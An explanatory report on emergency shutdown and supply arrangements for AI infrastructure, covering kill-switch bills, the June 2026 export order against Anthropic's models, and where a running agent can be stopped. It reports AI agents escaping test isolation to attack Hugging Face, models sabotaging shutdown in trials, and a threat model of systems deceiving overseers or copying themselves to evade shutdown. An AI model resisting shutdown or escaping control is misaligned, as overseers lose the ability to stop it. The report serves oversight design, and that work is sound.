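# Centralised emergency arrangements for AI infrastructure: shutdowns, shortages and precedents

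## What would be centralised, and for which emergencies?

Centralised emergency arrangements for AI infrastructure are rules and institutions that let one body act on behalf of many when an AI system becomes dangerous or when AI services that people depend on fail. This body, called an emergency authority, might order a company to shut down a model or decide which users keep their service while computing capacity is short.

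On 23 July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system (Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The same year, a group of British MPs proposed giving ministers powers to close data centres. On 18 September, the governor of California ordered an expert panel to consider a kill switch for advanced AI, according to The Indian Express (2026), which also reported that the House bill had stalled. All of these proposals respond to the need to stop a system, and they treat the loss of AI services, if they address it at all, as a side effect to minimise.

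### The chain behind an AI service

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised processors and time on them. Anyone who holds the weights and enough compute can run the model, so control over a running system depends largely on control over the weights, the compute and their connections to users.

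When a hospital doctor uses an AI program to summarise patient records, the request goes to the firm that built the program (the deploying firm), which passes it through a programming interface to the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs on processors in a data centre, which draws its power from the public grid and often belongs to a cloud operator, a company that rents out compute. Any of these parties can interrupt the doctor's service, though each would interrupt something different.

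The number of parties an authority would have to deal with varies greatly from link to link. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at the links with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares and multiplies the sum by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted who owns the processors.

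| Link | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturers. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of AI processors at about 86% and TSMC's share of advanced chip packaging at about 90%; ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators |
| Data centre | Mostly large technology companies. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |
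| Cloud operator | Three firms hold 63% of the market, in Akimitsu's figures |
| Model developer | About a dozen providers, the largest with 19% of usage on one platform that Akimitsu sampled |
| Deploying firm | Any business or public body that builds a product on a model |
| User | The person or organisation that relies on the product |

Advanced packaging is as concentrated as a market of about 1.2 equal-sized firms, cloud computing as one of about seven, and the use of leading models as one of nearly nine. The real numbers are probably somewhat lower, because Akimitsu leaves the smallest participants out of the squared sum, and the figure for models comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers. Concentration is also a poor guide to who can stop what. For example, an order to ASML would change the future supply of chips but would not stop a model that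 is already running.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the parties as a network, with arrows running from suppliers to the organisations they supply. A supplier's descendants are all the organisations that can be reached by following the arrows from it. One company may hold several places in the network. The compute that Google owns, for example, serves its research arm Google DeepMind, its other internal uses and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when another company uses a developer's model in its own products, the developer may lack operational control over the compute involved.

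A developer cannot shut down an open-weight model once it has published the weights, because it cannot withdraw them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, contrasts such publicly accessible models with proprietary ones, which companies host and typically offer through restricted interfaces. Open-weight models are in substantial use. Chinese ones alone accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, by Akimitsu's count, though a single platform may not represent the whole market.

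### Two emergencies that pull against each other

In what may be called a stop emergency, an AI system does or threatens serious harm, and someone has to halt it. The cause may be a person misusing the system or a loss of control, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes an example from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some 1,200 AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. The agents got around the barriers meant to isolate them from one another and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

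A supply emergency is the loss or shortage of an AI service that people need. If a hospital's record system, the local ambulance dispatcher and a pharmacy chain all rely on the same model, and the data centre that runs it loses power, all three fail together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many systems because they share a component. Shortages can also build up slowly, far up the supply chain. China put gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise barely matters, but a manufacturer that cannot get the metal cannot make the chip.

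A measure against one emergency can cause the other. In the network that Cen and colleagues describe, halting an organisation near the top affects all its descendants, so the hospital may lose its service along with the attacker. Something similar happened in June 2026, when a US order directed at foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill mentioned above, partly addresses this problem by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security, when writing the rules, to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The possible measures include moving an operation to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model. Such a substitute, which may also be a manual procedure, is called a fallback.

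Protection against outages can also make a deliberate shutdown harder. Data centres have robust backup systems that save workloads during an outage. These would protect a dangerous AI system as well as a hospital's service, and The Indian Express lists them among the obstacles to a kill switch.

An authority can therefore make two errors: a missed stop, which leaves a dangerous system running or halts it too late, and a wrongful stop, which halts a system when the danger does not justify it. Perez finds that even the emergency button on an escalator is open to both. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button without cause, and the sudden halt can injure people on the steps.

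### Detecting, deciding, carrying out, restoring

In the escalator case, the machinery worked and the law allowed any passer-by to use it, but the decision failed. An emergency arrangement has four tasks: detecting the danger or shortage, deciding on a response, carrying it out, and restoring normal operation. Different parties can perform these tasks, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No central body took part. Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but during those four days it did not know whom to ask to halt the agents where they were running.

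A public office that centralised detection but had no power to give orders might have matched the two companies' reports sooner. It would have needed those reports quickly. The House bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, almost four times as long as OpenAI needed to find the source. In a supply emergency, the difficulty is knowing who depends on whom. Cen and colleagues assembled more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among roughly 9,700 organisations, but they warn that their map omits private deals. An authority that had to judge which hospitals would lose service would need information that companies do not publish.

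A central body can make the decisions while companies carry them out, as under the House bill, where the department gives the order and the company acts on it. Alternatively, a central operator can carry out decisions made by many different parties. A cloud operator that hosts many developers' models is already in this position to some extent, since it can cut off any one of them at the request of the developer, a court or a regulator.

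Restoring is the easiest task to forget. The House bill requires a company under orders to preserve the model's weights and operating records, but it sets no restart condition, a requirement that must be met before a stopped system may run again. A law could instead let companies decide when to stop their systems and centralise only the restart decision, which a regulator would make. In a shortage, restoring service also means deciding who gets it back first.

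### Three degrees of centralisation

At the lightest degree of centralisation, a public body sets common standards, while private companies build the means of shutting down, monitor their own systems and decide when to act. Part of the House bill takes this approach. It would have the department's cybersecurity agency publish voluntary standards for shutting down a covered AI system. For supply emergencies, the equivalent might be a standard set of priority tiers. Cloud operators would apply these on their own, serving some classes of users before others when capacity is short.

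A coordinator can give orders, and its main one against a dangerous AI system is the stop order, a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down the system or the facility running it. The emergency powers in the House bill are of this kind. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and confirm that it had done so. The bill would not create a universal button or give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. Officials could verify compliance through audits or inspections, and defiance could cost a company up to $20 million a day. In a shortage, a coordinator would instead tell cloud operators whom to serve. Grid operators use a comparable power when they order load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some users to keep the rest of the grid running.

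Under direct state control, officials can shut systems down themselves. The closest proposal is the British amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give a minister emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to install shutdown equipment, hold regular emergency exercises and, after an incident, introduce mitigation and monitoring before resuming. Eleven MPs supported the amendment; the government had not endorsed it. The amendment falls short of full direct control because the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court.

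Older law also blurs the boundary between a coordinator and direct control. A step-in power is a government's right to direct a private operator's response to an emergency, as a coordinator would, or to take it over, which is direct control. In the most centralised arrangement, the state would also run the AI systems. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to develop advanced AI and seeks unilateral control over its development worldwide. They consider this unacceptably dangerous, though they count the centralised ability to impose safeguards among its advantages.

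### The several meanings of "kill switch"

Much of the public debate uses one phrase for several different measures. The House bill alone requires companies to be able to do four things: stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. These have different effects. Ending customers' access, for example, would not have halted the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's own test. The bill also asks the department to consider a graduated response, a fixed series of measures that get stricter as the danger grows. Under such a response, a company might slow a model down or disable one of its capabilities before anyone shuts it off.

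Elsewhere the phrase refers to different things. The British amendment would apply to whole data centres as well as AI systems, and some experts want to build the switch into the processors, a change that The Indian Express says could take years. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting dangerous AI development worldwide. Perez objects to the image of a switch itself, arguing that a device does not settle who may use it or on what evidence. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

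No single worldwide switch exists in any of these senses. AI systems run in data centres around the world, under different owners and governments, and copies of open-weight models can run wherever there is enough compute. Barnett and Scher are proposing that governments build the Off Switch. Developers are also spread across countries. Of the 164 frontier models from 2025 in Akimitsu's sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68, so an order binding every American developer would have covered fewer than half of the models.

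## What happened when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026?

An order to a single American developer can affect users in every country. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models within hours. The model that had been available to the public returned 19 days later. Congress had never given the department a power designed for stopping an AI model, so the department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad.

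### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, and it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges and block requests that look like hacking. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

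Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the jailbreak with White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios counted at least five other companies that contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

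The two sides disagree about what came next. Officials say they tried hard to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, says the effort lasted around 24 hours. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without offering details.

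The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, whereas the earlier phone call had allowed 90 minutes to comply. The models were offline by about 10 pm.

The letter restricted foreign access to the models but did not order a shutdown. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Americans could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable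 way to check users' nationality in real time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted the models to be unavailable to everyone. That is a guess about motive, though Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes one official as saying that the letter followed a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release.

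### An export licence as a stop order

The US government used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, can use such a letter to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular exports. The bureau had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). They are useful in an emergency because the bureau can act quickly, without publishing a draft rule and waiting for comments.

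Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground poorly fits an order that covered foreigners from every country, including allies, and the law firm knows of no precedent for using it that way.

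The harder legal question is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. When a developer in Toronto sends a prompt to Fable 5, the weights stay on the server and only the answer is sent back. Export law also covers "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. But neither the developer in Toronto nor a Canadian using the model in Boston sees its weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release, and notes that the bureau itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The bureau had also told cloud companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export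 controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

The first of Commerce's two possible replies is that access may leak some of the technology even if the weights aren't transferred, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the rules on deemed exports leave out even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

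The other reply is that the regulations may cover the answers themselves. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which Rozenshtein thinks arguably includes an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. On that theory the government could restrict dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use it would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them. The letter also named the models without mentioning particular outputs.

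The models' weights are the clearest case for export control, but a rule limited to them would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June. Legion dropped its claims after the government rescinded the order, according to Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so the case did not settle whether the order was lawful.

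### How serious was the safeguard failure?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the administration then acted "reluctantly". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* adds that the National Security Agency examined Amazon's findings and concluded that users could strip the safeguards, though this is a second-hand report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within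 the Commerce Department.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June it said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

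The company ran these tests on its own product while the product was off the market, though they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Other experts told CyberScoop that nobody had shown a way to reach the new and dangerous capabilities that worried officials.

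Anthropic and US officials were to some extent assessing different risks. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers got out of the model with what anyone could get elsewhere, and it seems to have added little. Officials were worried about what else the same method might unlock, given what Mythos 5 could do without the safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class, and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. On the published evidence, the order looks more like a wrongful stop than a justified one. That judgement is provisional because Lutnick's letter gave no reasons and outsiders cannot check whether officials had evidence of something worse.

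The history between the two sides makes the case harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge later ruled the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism. That ruling concerned a different department and does not establish Lutnick's motives.

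The government also had a more specific worry about who had access to Mythos. It had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also lists fear of unauthorised Chinese access among the reported causes. If these reports are right, repairing the safeguard would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

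### Who lost what

Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers had a fallback and lost only the strongest version. The company objected that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so that figure can only describe how many people could use it, since few of them would have had time to depend on it. Legion said in its court filing that it did depend on the model, claiming to have lost the tool "at the center of its development" and calling the harm existential. A plaintiff has reason to put its harm strongly, but the filing does document that an American company had engineers it could no longer assign to work with the model. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that most AI contracts do not adequately cover the sudden loss of a model through government action.

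Cyber-defenders had more at stake. Anthropic had recently opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, many of which were using it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Moussouris made the same request on her company's website. The defenders' loss of a tool is well documented, but it is an inference that attackers benefited from it. The executives' letter, as reported, does not mention a breach that the models would have prevented.

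Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments also lost access, and that several were already using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in critical systems. The order added little protection against hostile states, because Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system that US national security depends on, yet the order made a company do this to US allies. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a country that relies on others for its technology can be unplugged overnight. CEPA, a policy institute, says Chinese competitors are gaining ground because of the episode, but gives no figures on customers who switched.

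### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the weekend and met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled a day later. One difficulty was that officials had given different conditions for lifting the restriction. Sacks said it could be lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. The press also reported a demand for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak, but it had no control over the government's security.

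On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could vet its users one by one. A letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

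In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. However, the classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic also says that the government's testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding seems at odds with the order, which was justified by the weakness of the old safeguards.

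The company also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside compute for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the reversal to these commitments. It is hard to say whether the technical repair or the promises did more to end the ban.

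### What worked and what was missing

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak quickly, in two days at most, but the news reached the cabinet through a call their chief executive happened to have booked. There was no agreed scale for rating the finding. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are sound, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first of these.

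The decision took about a day. Kessler confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and said the law did not require them to. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether his department had held other models to the same standard, and who would decide on restoring access. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the kill-switch bill five weeks later. Export law offered a more orderly route. Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could publish a control with technical thresholds, which would tell every developer in advance what capabilities were likely to trigger action.

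Execution was the strongest part of the shutdown. Anthropic took the models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, without giving the government access to its servers. But the order restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic had no way to separate users on that basis, so the shutdown affected far more people than the order's text required. Narrower measures existed, and the government eventually accepted two of them. An approved list might have been workable for Mythos 5 on the first day, because the model already had a small, known group of users. The new classifier took time to train. Until it was ready, Anthropic might have sent all of Fable 5's security-related requests to an older model, though nobody has shown that it could have set this up in 90 minutes.

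Restoring access took much longer than cutting it off, partly because "until further notice" set no condition for restarting and no review date. The government can still use this improvised power. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the president's executive order of 2 June. That order, which is officially voluntary, asks developers to share powerful models with the government before release. Kessler expected more rules but gave no standard for the next "is informed" letter. By then, OpenAI had limited the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

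## Where can a running AI system be stopped?

Anthropic could take two models offline in under five hours because it controlled access to both. An AI agent is usually harder to stop because its parts run in different places and belong to different owners. A company might write the agent program, rent a server for it from a hosting firm, send requests over the internet to a developer's model, and connect the program to email and bank accounts that other firms operate.

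Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model produces only a request to send one. The program reads the request and sends the email through an account for which it holds the passwords or digital keys. Because the program is ordinary software, people can stop it by ordinary means, such as closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces.

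### Six points of interruption

Perez identifies six places to interrupt a running AI system: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. These are ordered roughly from the most precise to the bluntest.

Stopping a system at the model means telling the model to halt and relying on it to comply. The developer shapes this behaviour in training, and the deploying firm can add standing instructions. If the model complies, the agent takes no further steps and nobody else loses service, but compliance is unreliable. Perez cites Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which takes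 priority over a user's messages. These trials used artificial dilemmas. In a benchmark built from realistic, harmless situations, resistance to shutdown was about 16%. Agents can also obey too easily. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. Perez concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls outside its reach.

An agent's connections to tools can be cut by the deploying firm, which granted them, or by the bank, email provider or other service it connects to. Either can revoke a credential, which stops the agent from acting through that account and affects no one else. A milder measure is to narrow the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read invoices but not pay them. The program and the model keep running, and the agent can still use any connection that hasn't been closed.

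The deploying firm or its hosting company controls the server that runs the agent program. Suspending this server stops that copy of the program from taking new actions. The model still serves everyone else, any other copy of the program keeps running, and a payment already scheduled at the bank still goes out.

The servers running the model belong to the developer or a cloud operator. Shutting them all down cuts off the model for the program and for every other customer's program. It does not stop the program itself, which may be set up to call another company's model when the first fails. There may also be many servers to shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual machines, but the strongest systems run across many at once.

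Whoever owns or operates the machines can already power down their processors. This stops every job on those chips, no matter whose it is. The agent program may keep going, because it usually runs on a general-purpose processor in another building. Some proposals would also let a chip's manufacturer or a government disable the chip remotely.

A data centre can draw power from the public grid and from its own generators. Cutting both stops everything in the building, but systems elsewhere keep running. Cutting only the grid supply may not stop anything, because the generators can take over.

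The victim of an AI agent's attack can also defend itself, even if it controls none of these six points. Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems before anyone had traced it, but this kind of defence leaves the agents running and able to attack other targets.

### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, orders the possible responses by severity. Each response is to be used when the ones before it have failed.

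| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deploying firm | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud operator | It has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
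| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses compute outside the United States |

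The ladder includes two steps that Perez's list of places does not. One is detecting that there is something to stop. The other is cutting a building's internet links, which would isolate an agent without switching it off. The ladder does not include controls inside the chips.

Colgan and colleagues argue that failures of the first five of the six rungs are related, because a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown, or interfere with the computers that would carry it out. If each of those five rungs failed one time in ten and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. But in a common-mode failure, where one cause defeats all five, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. They see signs from testing that the first two rungs can already fail, though that falls well short of evidence that a system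 could defeat all of them.

Their example involves a less capable system. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer cannot shut the agent down, because the licence gives it no operational control over the modified model or the hardware. Nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, so revoking them one at a time would miss some.

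In such a case, a shutdown depends mainly on the data centre operator. It can switch off the rented machines without knowing anything about the model, provided somebody can tell it which machines they are. If it refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, with cutting the grid supply a weak fallback at best. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that a court order could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

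### Why cutting power comes last

Cutting power is the least precise of the available ways to stop a running AI system, and the most disruptive. A shared data centre may hold a hospital's records as well as the dangerous agent, and a power cut would take both offline. Officials also have to find the right building first. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so a copy could run in buildings that are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than those that could have trained it.

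Even in the right building, the lights may stay on. Data centres have equipment that watches for disturbances on the grid and automatically switches to backup power, and a severed grid connection is just the sort of event it is there for. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia alone has had at least three:

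- In July 2024 equipment failed on a transmission line, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their generators, according to Quartz (2026), which relies on a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The Wall Street Journal put the number at about 70, in an article that alchristie (2026), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, reproduces.
- In February 2025 a high-voltage line malfunctioned, and about 40 data centres switched over, according to the same article.
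- In the summer of 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres that depended on it ran on backup power for "several days", according to Virginia's environmental agency, which The BayNet quotes. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators* identifies the source as diesel generators.

The Loudoun fire is the most useful of these for judging a power cut as an emergency measure, because it shows that generators can keep data centres running for days. Cutting grid power would therefore do little to stop an agent that can do serious harm in an hour. US officials even treat running on generators as a public service. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use them during a heatwave, leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators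 during heatwave*).

An authority could also order the operator to turn off the generators, but an operator willing to do that could shut down the servers instead. Cutting the grid connection is mainly useful against an operator who refuses to cooperate or cannot be reached, and in that case the generators will start.

Some data centres have no grid connection to cut. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) lists OpenAI and its partners Oracle and Crusoe among the main developers of sites that generate their own electricity. At a smaller off-grid site in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026 and the operator switched to diesel. Northern Virginia Magazine describes what appears to be the same event at a Vantage data centre. When a resident complained about the generators, the head of the state's environmental agency replied that it had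 no regulatory authority to stop their use in such an emergency. He was answering a complaint under environmental rules, and another official might have had other powers.

Axios also reports that a data centre at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of trouble with its on-site power and cooling equipment. Physical measures could therefore shut down a data centre if they reached everything it depends on. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut might still help against a moderately dangerous system that runs at a known site and cannot quickly move. They think it is unlikely to work against one that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

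### Licences for chips

Controls inside the processors would avoid some of these problems, because generators cannot restart a chip that has been disabled. In one proposed design, each chip needs a licence that expires after a set time. An issuing body, which could be the manufacturer or a government agency, sends digitally signed renewals, and a circuit on the chip checks each signature. If no valid renewal arrives before the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. The issuer can therefore stop or slow the chips in a hostile data centre by withholding the next renewal, without having to get a shutdown command through.

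Such controls are still proposals. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technical readiness of dozens of measures for restricting AI. They gave a "low" grade to monitoring or restricting computing through mechanisms in the hardware, meaning that no working prototype existed and important aspects remained undefined. They gave a "high" grade, meaning no technical obstacle, to controls that a data centre applies to its own machines. They describe these July 2025 grades as preliminary. Perez cites a paper from the same year in which James Petrie proposes off-switches embedded in AI chips. A control that needs new circuitry would cover only chips made after its introduction.

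An accidental lapse would stop a chip just as a deliberate refusal would. If the issuer's servers failed or somebody lost the signing key, chips would stop even though no AI system had done anything wrong and nobody had decided to stop them. If many data centres relied on one issuer, this wrongful stop could affect them all at once, as a common-mode failure.

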